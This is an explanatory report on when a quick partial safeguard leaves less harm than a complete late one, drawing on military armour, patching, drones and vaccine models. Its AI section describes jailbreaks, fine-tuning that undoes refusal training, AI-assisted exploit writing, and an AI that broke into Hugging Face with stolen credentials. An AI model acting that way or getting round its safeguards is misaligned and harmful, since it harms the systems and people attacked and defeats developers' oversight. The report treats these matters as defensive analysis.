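# Fast partial safeguards or complete late ones: deciding when the threat changes quickly

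## What the choice is and who has to make it

People who guard others against a changing danger often have to choose between a protective measure that is ready soon but incomplete and one that is thorough but late. The US Army faced that choice in Iraq in 2003. Its soldiers drove Humvees, light utility vehicles with little protection, and roadside bomb attacks rose that year to more than 100 a month, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Armor & Countermeasure Timeline Key Points*. In September the Army set a requirement for 8,400 kits of add-on armour, and in October an Army laboratory designed and built the first 40. The kit, which Defense Update's *Humvee Armor Survivability Kit (ASK)* describes, consisted of armoured doors and seatbacks, a bulletproof windscreen and a reinforced floor. It could not change the Humvee's flat bottom, which leaves a crew more vulnerable to mines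 than a V-shaped hull does, as Defense Industry Daily's *$80.8M More in the Up-Armored Humvee Two-Step* points out. The Pentagon approved production of a new mine-resistant vehicle only in February 2007, by the account in GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the US government for Congress.)

The armour kit is an **interim safeguard**, a measure that people put in place quickly, knowing it to be incomplete, until a better one is ready. The new vehicle is the **complete solution**, which meets the full requirement but takes longer to arrive. **Exposure** means the people, systems or uses that the threat can reach in a given period, here the crews on Iraqi roads.

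**Lead time** runs from recognising a need to having the measure working where it is needed, including the time to install it, which is easy to forget. In November 2003 the Army decided it needed at least 3,780 armour kits for its trucks. Stars and Stripes (2006), reporting on a GAO audit, says the kits were delivered in 2005 and that the Army did not finish fitting them until 18 months after it identified the need.

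Meanwhile, the threat changes. A **threat cycle** is the time it takes an attacker, a disease or a technology to change enough to weaken a given defence. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2006) describes how bombs in Iraq changed from single mortar rounds to several linked explosives and then to suicide car bombs. **Residual risk** is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. Some soldiers had an Iraqi machine shop make them doors of quarter-inch mild steel, and a speaker at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives described meeting a soldier who was seriously injured despite having such a door.

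### Three courses of action

A decision-maker can cover the exposure now with an interim safeguard, wait for the complete solution, or reduce the exposure until the solution arrives. People most easily overlook the last option. US Central Command chose it when it banned unarmoured vehicles from leaving secured bases after 15 February 2005, which meant giving up whatever those vehicles would have done outside. An AI company does something similar when it keeps a finished model from the public. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has put off the general release of some of its models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. Waiting without reducing the exposure is also a decision, because it leaves people unprotected until the complete solution arrives. The harm each option leaves can partly be calculated.

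An organisation can use a partial safeguard while it works on the complete one. The US Marine Corps had to send forces to Iraq by March 2004 and could not get the right armour steel in time, so it fitted 1,169 trucks with interim armour. This armour stopped the gunfire then common but gave only limited protection against bombs, and Marine Corps officials told GAO that they knew this. By September the Corps had fitted 1,438 trucks with armour that met the requirement, and it then began to give 900 of them armour built into the body.

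Work on a fast partial safeguard competes with work on a complete one when both need the same scarce resource. Money is the obvious example. Between 2003 and 2005 the Army spent $1.5 billion on add-on armour and $1.8 billion on new vehicles, according to Government Executive (2005). Those sums alone do not show that either effort left the other short of money, but in December 2004 the House Armed Services Committee found that a supplier of bomb countermeasures was laying off production staff because its Army funding was running out. The scarce resource can also be the equipment being protected. Marine units used their trucks so constantly that they could not spare them for the workshop, so the weaker armour stayed on longer.

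At AI companies, engineers and computing power are scarce. Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% in computing overhead.

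### The case for going early and the case for caution

One view is that an early partial measure protects people sooner and teaches its makers what a better one should be. Duvall (2012) states this view clearly in *Be Quick, Be Useable, Be On Time*, which she wrote as a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She criticizes the conventional sequence of full specification, long development and one big test at the end. She cites a Pentagon study in which 32 large information systems took, on average, more than seven years to deliver a first capability. She prefers a cycle in which a team delivers something usable, learns from its users and improves it.

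Duvall's argument rests on two claims. The first is that users struggle to say what they need until they have handled a working version, so a long specification phase may do less to make a system complete than its planners expect. When the Air Force sent ground troops an early receiver for live video from aircraft, the troops began listing improvements at once, and by 2009 the device was in its fifth generation. The second is that conventional programmes focus mainly on executing the process correctly and should give more weight to the risk to the person left with nothing.

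This evidence is stronger for software than for armour or medicines. Duvall interviewed three teams already using the method on intelligence software, along with officials who sponsored or managed such work. All three teams had delivered something useful, so her sample cannot show how often the method fails. One team issued a new release every 17 days, which makes a bad release fairly easy to correct. She concedes that the approach does not suit every programme and that speed conflicts with exhaustive testing and security checks.

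The cautious view is that hurried measures give false assurance, cost more to repair and displace the real fix. A commentator on Military.com argued in *Frag Kit 6 to go on MRAPs* (2007) that the Pentagon had spent billions on the mine-resistant vehicle and disrupted its other vehicle programmes, yet the vehicle now needed extra armour against a bomb that, as he remembered the promises, it was supposed to defeat. GAO said more soberly that producing, testing and fielding the vehicle at the same time had met an urgent need, but that tests still under way might reveal faults in vehicles already built.

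False assurance is also a worry with AI safeguards. The research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of two leading models held under its tests, while those of two others were each broken for under $300.

The armour record doesn't settle the matter for either side. GAO criticised the services in 2006 for providing protection late, and two years later it described the problems that haste had caused. Much of the disagreement seems to be about particulars, namely whether users know what the interim safeguard fails to stop and how easily its makers can correct it once it is in use. It also matters whether work on the interim safeguard takes people away from the complete solution or teaches them how to build it.

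### Who decides

Defence ministries make this choice for soldiers, drug regulators for patients, and software security teams for the systems they run. If normal procurement would be too slow to meet a danger, a commander can file an **urgent operational need**, a formal request for equipment that the ministry handles outside the normal process. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant an **emergency use authorisation**, which allows a medical product to be used in an emergency with less evidence than full approval requires. If a software flaw has no repair yet, a security team can apply a **workaround**, a change that stops attackers from exploiting the flaw but doesn't repair it, such as switching off the affected feature.

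AI companies differ from all of these, including defence ministries and drug regulators, in that they often create the exposure themselves, by building a capability and releasing it, and can therefore also withhold it. Mathur, citing an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. One company's restraint may therefore remove less exposure than it appears to if a rival soon releases an equal model.

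### How AI companies guard their models

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It poses a threat because people may use it for help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and because it may act on its own in ways its developer did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several such incidents that year.

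*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the fullest description of the usual safeguards. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers are describing their own practice, though they are fairly frank about its weaknesses.

Initial training gives a model broad abilities and no built-in safety rules. Developers then add **refusal training**, in which they show the model examples of declining dangerous requests and reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. This changes how the model behaves but doesn't remove its ability to help with those requests. A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, for example by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Developers can train against each jailbreak they find, but too much of this training makes the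 model start to decline legitimate medical questions.

A **safeguard classifier** is a separate program that reads a model's requests or answers and blocks or reroutes dangerous ones. Building one involves a smaller version of the choice between fast and thorough. A developer can instruct an existing language model to act as the classifier, which is quick to set up but slow and expensive to run on heavy traffic. Training a dedicated classifier takes longer but usually costs less per request. A third option, the probe, is cheaper and reads the model's internal calculations instead of its text. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model, and it may miss cases unlike those it was trained on.

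**Monitoring** tracks use over time. Stored logs let a company find patterns of misuse that a check on single messages would miss, and human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases, though slowly and with some loss of privacy for users. **Access limits** restrict who may use a model and what it may interact with. A company can verify identities, reserve riskier abilities for approved researchers, release the model in stages, or run it in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts its contact with other systems.

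Developers stack these measures because each one can fail. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes layers that should catch one another's failures. According to the Forum, the field still lacks reliable ways to measure how well a model's trained behaviour will hold up. This could mean that every AI safeguard now in use is an interim one. The Army could order its new vehicle, but nobody can yet say when a complete solution for AI will be ready.

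Most of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. An **open-weight model** has public parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so its developer cannot recall or update every copy. Users can retrain it, and research that the Frontier Model Forum cites found that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo refusal training. If such a model is released with an interim safeguard, the copies already in circulation may therefore never receive a replacement.

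Companies publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to a model's abilities. These frameworks are built around **capability thresholds**, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The company tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the company applies safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some companies now present that judgement as a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

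OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve provide for safeguards on released models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The frameworks change quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own by August.

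Public authorities have begun to oversee these documents. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk. In the passages METR quotes, both let the developer set the thresholds. Amodei has called for laws that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

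## Estimating how fast the threat moves and how long the solution will take

A protective measure has to work against the threat as it will be when the measure arrives. A planner therefore needs to estimate the lead time and the threat cycle in the same unit and from the same starting event. Dividing the lead time by the threat cycle gives the number of times the threat is likely to change before anyone can use the measure. If a threat changes every 90 days, a repair that takes 30 days will meet roughly the threat its makers designed it for. If the repair takes 360 days, the threat will have changed four times, and the makers have to design for a threat they have not yet seen.

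A common starting event matters because people count from different dates. If a supplier counts from the order and a security team counts from the first warning, you can compare their figures only after adding the weeks between the warning and the order to the supplier's figure.

### Which part of the lead time is longest

Lead time has five parts: recognising the need, approving a response, developing it, testing it and rolling it out. Shortening a short part changes little, so the planner should find out which part is longest. For software repairs, the longest part is usually not development, though it is easy to assume that it is.

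When a software flaw becomes public, defenders race to repair it before attackers have an exploit, or code that takes advantage of the flaw. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models this race mathematically, using earlier field data. For 78% of flaws, the software's maker has a repair, or patch, ready before disclosure. For the rest, the share with a patch after t days is 1 − exp(−(t/18.2)^0.57), so half of these late patches arrive within about ten days. Owners install patches much more slowly. The share of systems with an available patch installed after t days is 1 − exp(−t/144), which takes about 100 days to reach half.

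Attackers also need time to develop exploits. Using a public archive of exploits, Lohn and Jackson estimated the share of flaws that have an exploit by day t as 0.135 × t^0.349 × exp(−0.00079t). They multiplied this by the share of systems still unpatched to estimate the share of systems attackers could break into. For flaws disclosed before a patch exists, that share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. On day 55 the exploit formula gives about 52%, which implies that about 78% of systems are unpatched (0.52 × 0.78 = 0.41).

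They then changed the delays to see which mattered. Removing the time spent writing patches lowered the exploitable share only slightly. Making exploits instant raised it sharply, and installing patches five times faster reversed much of that increase. To see why, suppose a flaw has both a patch and an exploit on the day of disclosure. Under the installation formula, 68% of systems are still open to attack after 55 days, compared with 15% if patches are installed five times faster.

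Lohn and Jackson do not offer these numbers as precise forecasts. Their installation rate comes from a 2015 study, and they assume that the delays are independent, although flaws that are quick to exploit may also be quick to patch. Newer data still show slow installation. According to Verizon's annual study of breaches, as reported in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier.

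*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why patching is slow. The researchers studied an Australian state health agency and the multinational company that patched its 1,500 servers, reading more than four years of meeting minutes and sitting in on 66 meetings. Of the 189 completed tasks they could classify, 132 ran late. About 54% of the delays occurred during installation, but the longest were in testing patches and assessing which ones were needed. Those delays averaged 3.6 months, although the agency's standard allowed one week for each step. A manager might therefore start with installation or testing, depending on whether they count the delays or measure their length.

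The most common cause of delay was waiting for other people. Poor coordination made up 24.9% of the 417 causes recorded, and late reports or information another 16.8%. Installing a patch usually meant restarting a server, so staff needed the hospital's consent. In one case the team asked to move a server's maintenance slot and still had no answer five weeks later, a delay that more programmers would not have shortened. The study covers a single health system with a lot of old medical software, so the durations may not hold elsewhere, though the causes probably do.

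Some organisations have also chosen to be slow. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They suggest that many firms made a fairly rational bet that attackers would not bother with them, and argue that AI will make this a bad bet by making each attack cheaper.

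The longest part may be different for AI safeguards. If a developer runs a model on its own computers, one change can reach every user, so rollout is probably short and most of the time goes into development and testing. Open-weight models are more like the hospital servers, because whoever holds a copy decides whether to update it.

### How quickly attackers use a software flaw

Published figures for how fast attackers move seem to contradict one another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was minus seven days. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, so attacks began, on average, seven days before the patch was available. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

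Using data from the security company VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports a median of 5 days, down from 8.5, between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list.

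Much of the disagreement comes from how each company measures the interval. Mandiant measures from the patch, and the other two measure from publication. Rapid7 includes only flaws that reach an official list, while VulnCheck includes many that never do, such as flaws in website plug-ins. A few attacks that began long before the patch also change a mean much more than a median. All three companies agree that the interval is shrinking, though they all sell security services.

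A planner can do more with the spread than with any of these averages. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) sorts 495 exploited flaws by the time from publication to the first evidence of attack:

| Time to first evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day, or before publication | 114 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

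Two of the flaws had no publication date. Ordinary patching comes too late for the 114 flaws in the top row, where only a safeguard already in place can help. A team that installed every patch within 31 days of publication would have fixed 304 of the 495 flaws (61%) before the first recorded attack, assuming that patches were available. Some attacks will have begun before anyone recorded them, so the true share is probably lower.

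These figures also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody attacked. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers had used about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The number they used is still growing, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. A planner needs to estimate both the chance of an attack and how soon it would come.

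In June 2026 the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others. CyberScoop reports a deadline of three days for a flaw that meets all four criteria: it is on a publicly reachable system, attackers can automate its use, it can give them control of the system, and they are already exploiting it. That deadline is much shorter than the median of 43 days.

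Some attacks have been developed even faster. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes an attacker who targeted PaperCut, a print-management program, and went from setting up a workspace to breaking into a real victim in under four hours. The attacker had started four days after the public advisory and reached at least 395 organisations, but gained full administrative control at only 12. A researcher writing in SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes using an AI model to help turn a patch for Drupal, a website system, into a working attack in 51 minutes. A person had to step in once when the model got stuck.

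Defenders may be starting too late even if they count the time they have from a flaw's disclosure. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, when he knew only roughly what it was about. If that becomes common, defenders will have to count from the first rumour of a flaw.

The SC Media commentary recommends recording the time taken to reduce the risk separately from the time taken to patch. Closing off the vulnerable feature may take an hour and the tested patch six weeks, a difference that a single figure for lead time would hide.

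### Drones and the equipment that stops them

Figures for drones are much rougher. Pete Newell, who ran the US Army's Rapid Equipping Force in Afghanistan from 2010 to 2013, writes in *The Drone War’s Real Problem Isn’t Technology — It’s Speed* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) that a new variant reaches the battlefield every week. Changing a drone's software to defeat a jammer takes hours, he says, while an American response takes months, even under the Pentagon's reformed procurement rules. He also remembers opponents changing the triggers on roadside bombs within weeks of each new jammer.

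These estimates come from an opinion article by Newell, a practitioner who now heads a company that works on military innovation. If a counter takes four months and a new variant appears weekly, about 17 variants will appear in the meantime, but many of them may not affect the counter. A jammer that blocks a radio link may fail after one software change, whereas an interceptor that rams the drone may keep working through dozens. The threat cycle therefore depends on both the defence and the threat. Newell notes that a Houthi drone that flies 1,500 kilometres to its target has little in common with the small piloted drones that attack a platoon. A single adaptation rate for "drones" in Ukraine and the Middle East would mislead planners.

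### How quickly AI models improve

For AI, researchers estimate how long an ability takes to double. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019.

Later estimates are somewhat slower, at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter horizon, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On the institute's own cyber tasks, recent models have exceeded the trend since 2024, so four months may be too long an estimate for cyber capability.

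The uncertainty is considerable. A correction by METR in March lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that level. Epoch AI, a research group, has newer data on a broader index of capabilities. The best score on that index rose by about 14 points a year in the two years to September 2026, which looks like steady progress. But the index can't settle the question, because a score in points has no doubling time.

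Suppose that a complete safeguard will take 18 months and that the time horizon doubles every four months. The horizon will double 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 times before the safeguard is ready, which multiplies it by 2^4.5, or about 23. If a model can now manage 16-hour tasks, its successor would manage tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With METR's 89 days the factor is about 71, and with 196 days it is about 7. A planner should consider the whole range, since a safeguard that is adequate for a 7-fold increase may not be adequate for a 71-fold one.

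None of these factors measures harm. The horizon is the length of task a model can complete, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they need, and how well their targets defend themselves. A person who wants to make a biological weapon, for example, still needs materials and a laboratory. Software gives some evidence that harm can grow more slowly than capability. Monthly disclosures of flaws roughly doubled between January and August 2026, according to the Google figures in Help Net Security. Yet Garrity found that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200 in the first half of the year, much as in 2024 and 2025.

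Harm could also grow faster than the horizon. If an attack has ten steps and a model can do nine, a skilled person still has to do the tenth. A small improvement that covers the last step could let many more people carry out the attack.

### How long a developer can keep a capability scarce

Withholding a model reduces exposure only until another model matches it, and if that model is open-weight, the exposure is permanent. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

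If those lags hold, a company that keeps a new model private for 18 months while it builds a complete safeguard can expect open-weight models to match it after four to seven months. For the remaining 11 to 14 months, keeping the model private still prevents misuse of that model, which may be easier to use, but a determined attacker can get the same ability from an open-weight model.

The lag is an average over tests, so open-weight models may take longer to match a closed model in real attacks. Restraint might also lengthen the lag. Some developers copy a closed model's abilities by training on its answers, which Kutscher describes as a distillation attack, and they cannot do this with a model they cannot access. But defenders may gain less time than the lag if the company starts work on the safeguard only after the model is finished.

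### Common mistakes in the estimates

Schedules are usually too optimistic. In the Australian hospital records, staff planned one week for a browser upgrade that took 11 months, including time spent waiting for someone to approve a quote. They planned two weeks for a job on patching rural servers that took seven months. When most earlier tasks have run late, the planned date is close to the best case. A better estimate gives a range based on how long similar work took. It should also include the waiting between steps, which a list of tasks tends to leave out.

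Another mistake is to fix the requirement at the start and then measure progress against it. In *Department of War Acquisitions & the Integration of Requirement Readiness Levels*, a thesis by two US Marines, Mannino and Smith (2026) criticise the Pentagon's old requirements process for having no formal way to feed experience from the field back into the specification. Performance targets written early then determined a programme's cost and schedule. A presidential commission complained of unclear requirements and too little user feedback in 1986, but the Pentagon did not order an end to the process until August 2025. Mannino and Smith add that even when planners do revise a requirement, the budget may not change to match. A programme can therefore meet its own schedule and still deliver protection against a threat that has since changed. Checking the requirement once per threat cycle would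 at least reveal this, although a team that rewrites it at every change may never finish.

People also mistake capability scores for threat levels. In 2026 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had made 23,019 findings in a project to look for software flaws. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published flaws, and only one of those to a confirmed attack. He concludes that the danger from AI-found flaws has so far been "real but modest". His count is a poor guide to next year's danger, though, because evidence of attacks often surfaces months after a flaw is published, and suppliers of online services often repair flaws without publishing them. The count may also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

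## Calculating which option leaves less harm

Once a planner has estimated the lead times and the threat cycle, they can add up the harm that each option leaves. In the simplest case, the organisation can either wait for the complete solution, with no protection in the meantime, or use an interim safeguard until the complete solution arrives. Comparing these two plans takes six numbers. Most planners will have only rough values for them, but doing the sum is a good way to find out which ones need a better estimate.

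### The break-even rule

- λ is the harm per month without protection, in whatever unit matters, such as injuries or compromised systems.
- T_f and T_c are the months in which the fast measure and the complete one start to work.
- e_f and e_c are their effectiveness, meaning the share of the harm that each prevents.
- d is the number of months by which work on the fast measure delays the complete one.

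Suppose for now that the harm per month and the effectiveness of each safeguard stay constant, and that the complete solution is more effective. The plans then differ only between T_f and T_c + d. Before T_f neither plan provides protection, and after T_c + d both have the complete solution in place.

Between T_f and T_c, the fast measure prevents λe_f of harm each month and waiting prevents none, so acting fast gains λe_f(T_c − T_f). Between T_c and T_c + d, an organisation that waited would already have the complete solution, while one that acted fast still has the weaker measure. Acting fast therefore loses λd(e_c − e_f). The net saving is

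λ[e_f(T_c − T_f) − d(e_c − e_f)]

and acting fast first leaves less harm if

e_f(T_c − T_f) > d(e_c − e_f).

λ has dropped out of the condition. The harm per month determines how much is at stake, and so how much the organisation should be willing to spend, but not which plan is better.

The numbers in this example and its variations below are illustrative. A threat causes 10 units of harm a month. A fast measure, ready in month 1, prevents half of it. A complete solution, due in month 12, prevents 90%, but work on the fast measure delays it by three months. The fast measure prevents 10 × 0.5 × 11 = 55 units before month 12. During the delay, it prevents 50% of the harm instead of 90%, which allows 10 × 3 × 0.4 = 12 more units. Building the fast measure first therefore prevents 43 more units of harm overall than waiting.

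The result is not very sensitive to the inputs. Waiting would become the better plan only if the delay reached almost 14 months or, with the delay at three months, if the fast measure prevented less than about 19% of the harm. A planner therefore does not need to know whether e_f is 0.4 or 0.6 before acting.

If the fast measure causes no delay, acting fast always leaves less harm. Duvall argues that an early version teaches its makers how to build a better one. If so, the delay d can be negative, and the gain from acting fast is larger still. The delay is probably the hardest of the six numbers to estimate, because it depends on what the same people would otherwise have done with their time.

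Harm may also grow. If it starts at 10 units a month and doubles every four months, roughly the recent doubling time of AI models' time horizons, deploying the partial safeguard first prevents about 71 units of harm. But delaying the complete solution by just over four months would cancel that benefit, down from almost 14 months, because the delay now comes when monthly harm is highest. Harm need not grow as quickly as capability, but a planner who expects it to grow should take more care to avoid delaying the complete solution.

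### When the protection wears off

Attackers adapt, so the assumption that e_f stays constant is often wrong. Suppose the fast measure starts at 0.5 and loses half its effectiveness every two months. Over the 14 months before the delayed complete solution arrives, it prevents

10 × 0.5 × (2 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^−7) ≈ 14 units.

Most of that comes in the first few months, and by month 15 the measure prevents less than 1% of the harm. An organisation that had waited would have had the complete solution from month 12 to month 15, preventing 10 × 0.9 × 3 = 27 units. Acting fast first now prevents about 13 fewer units of harm than waiting.

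Updates can reverse this result. If the team restores the fast measure to 0.5 every two months, its average effectiveness is about 0.36. It then prevents about 50 units of harm, and acting fast first leaves about 23 fewer units than waiting. But updates take staff, which could further delay the complete solution. Each further month of delay would add about 5 units of harm, so a little over four extra months would cancel the gain. If the fast measure takes more than about four months to lose half its effect, it beats waiting even without updates.

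The complete solution can also lose effectiveness before it arrives. If it was designed against the threat of month 0 and loses half its effectiveness each year, its effectiveness when it arrives in month 12 is 0.45 instead of 0.9. That is lower than the effectiveness of a fast measure maintained at 0.5.

| Illustrative case | Result of acting fast first |
|---|---|
| Neither measure loses effectiveness | Saves 43 units |
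| Fast measure halves every two months, without updates | Loses 13 |
| Fast measure halves every two months, and updates restore it each time | Saves 23 |
| Fast measure stays at 0.5, and the complete one halves every year | Saves 58 |
| Both lose effectiveness, without updates | Saves 2 |

In the last case the two plans are about equal. Comparing it with the second case shows that a planner will overrate waiting if they allow for ageing in the interim safeguard but assume the complete solution will work as well as specified when it arrives.

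### Vaccines in a growing epidemic

In an epidemic, each infection can lead to others, so protecting someone early prevents more harm than protecting them later. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups modelled whether a weaker vaccine could do more good than a stronger one that arrived later.

Paltiel, Zheng and Schwartz (2021), in *Speed Versus Efficacy*, compared a two-dose vaccine of 95% efficacy with hypothetical one-dose vaccines over six months. They assumed the two-dose vaccine reached 0.5% of the population a day, gave partial immunity after the first dose, and took four weeks to protect fully. The one-dose vaccines reached 0.75% a day and worked after two weeks. The table gives the efficacy a one-dose vaccine needed to match the two-dose one. R is the average number of people each infected person infects.

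| One-dose protection lasts | Infections, R = 1.8 | Deaths, R = 1.8 | Infections, R = 2.1 | Deaths, R = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For life | 55% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Six months on average | 75% | 60% | 70% | 45% |

The quick vaccine needs less efficacy when the disease spreads faster. It needs 15 to 20 percentage points more when protection wears off, the same effect as in the example above. The six-month horizon probably favors the quick vaccine, because the model doesn't count immunity lost after that. The model also starts both vaccines on the same day, so it has nothing that corresponds to d.

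Kim, Keskinocak and colleagues (2022), in *The balancing role of distribution speed against varying efficacy levels*, simulated one year of an epidemic in a population of 330 million, with a variant that lowered every vaccine's efficacy partway through the vaccination campaign. Without a vaccine, about 89% of people caught the disease. A vaccine whose efficacy fell from 95% to 90% when the variant appeared on day 50 reduced this to 77% if health workers gave it to 500,000 people a day. A vaccine whose efficacy fell from 65% to 60% left fewer people infected than that if they gave it at least 1.47 times as fast.

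When the stronger vaccine went out at twice the basic speed, the weaker one needed 2.95 times the basic speed to match it. The ratio is again about 1.47, close to the ratio of their effectiveness (95 ÷ 65, or 1.46). This suggests that measures that reach people one at a time can be roughly compared by multiplying each one's effectiveness by the number of people it reaches each month.

The date the variant appeared also mattered. Kim and colleagues compared a vaccine that fell from 95% to 60% with one that fell only from 75% to 70%, both at three times the basic speed. The steadier vaccine left slightly fewer people infected (63.3% against 64.7%) if the variant appeared on day 10, well before infections peaked. If it appeared on day 50, after the peak, the vaccine that started at 95% left clearly fewer infected (57.5% against 62.3%). So a planner who expects the threat to change before most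 of the harm occurs should give more weight to how well a measure will hold up. In these runs, people already protected by a vaccine stayed protected after the variant appeared. When the researchers let some of them become susceptible again, the weaker vaccine needed 1.6 times the speed instead of 1.47.

El Deeb and Jalloul's *Efficacy versus abundancy* (2022) has the closest model to the choice between fast and complete safeguards. It compares a vaccine of 52% efficacy, available immediately, with one of 92% efficacy that arrives 30 days later and is given at the same daily rate. The early vaccine led to fewer deaths at all three rates of spread tested. The late one produced more immunity and eventually fewer infections. With a reproduction number (R) of 1.1, active cases under the late vaccine fell below those under the early one after about 100 days.

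The option that minimises deaths differs from the one that minimises infections partly because El Deeb and Jalloul assumed that a vaccinated person who caught the disease was a fifth as likely to die as an unvaccinated one, whichever vaccine they had received. A vaccine with 52% efficacy against infection then gives about 90% protection against death (1 − 0.48 × 0.2), compared with 98% for the stronger vaccine. That difference was too small to justify waiting a month. A planner should therefore estimate effectiveness separately for each kind of harm. For instance, a safeguard classifier may stop most casual misuse of an AI model but very little skilled misuse.

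Speed can also matter more than precise targeting. *Modelling optimal vaccination strategy for SARS-CoV-2 in the UK* simulated an epidemic that had been growing for two months before vaccination began, and found that a fast, untargeted campaign did far better than a slow one that vaccinated people in the ideal order. A study of low- and middle-income countries, described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rapid rollout of COVID vaccine as important as its efficacy* (2021), similarly found that prompt buying and distribution were likely to matter more than small differences in efficacy. But a high pace of vaccination did not fully make up for low coverage, according to Mass General's *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a summary of related research.

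All of these results come from simulations, and in the vaccine comparisons the researchers chose how much faster the weaker vaccine would be. Those comparisons also didn't include a country that starts with the weaker vaccine and switches to the stronger one, which is how most people would use an interim safeguard.

### Weak tests used often

Frequent use can also make up for a measure's low accuracy. Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky (2020), in *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening*, modelled an 80-day semester at a college with 5,000 students, ten of whom arrived with undetected infections. Ten more infections came in from outside each week, and R was 2.5. In the model, the college tested every student on a schedule and isolated those who tested positive.

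| Screening | Infections | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test that detects 70% of infections, every two days | 243 | $2.3 million |
| Test that detects 90% of infections, every week | 1,118 | $2.8 million |
| No tests, isolation of students with symptoms only | 4,970 | Not given |

Testing every two days was cheaper than testing weekly because the weaker test cost $10 and the better one $50. The more frequent schedule worked because it found infected students sooner. With a test every two days, an infected student waits one day on average for the first test and sometimes needs another, so detection takes roughly 1.9 days. With the better test every week, it takes roughly 4.3 days, and the student can infect others throughout.

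Testing even more often brought smaller gains. Moving from testing every three days to every two days cost about $5,700 per infection prevented, and moving from there to daily testing cost $28,400. The researchers estimated that a college should pay up to $8,500 per infection prevented, so they preferred testing every two days.

False alarms were the main side effect. With tests every two days, an average of 76 students were in isolation at any time, and only 28 of them had the virus. With daily tests, reducing the share of healthy students wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.3% cut the number of healthy students in isolation from 95 to 15. The researchers concluded that avoiding false alarms would matter far more than catching every infection.

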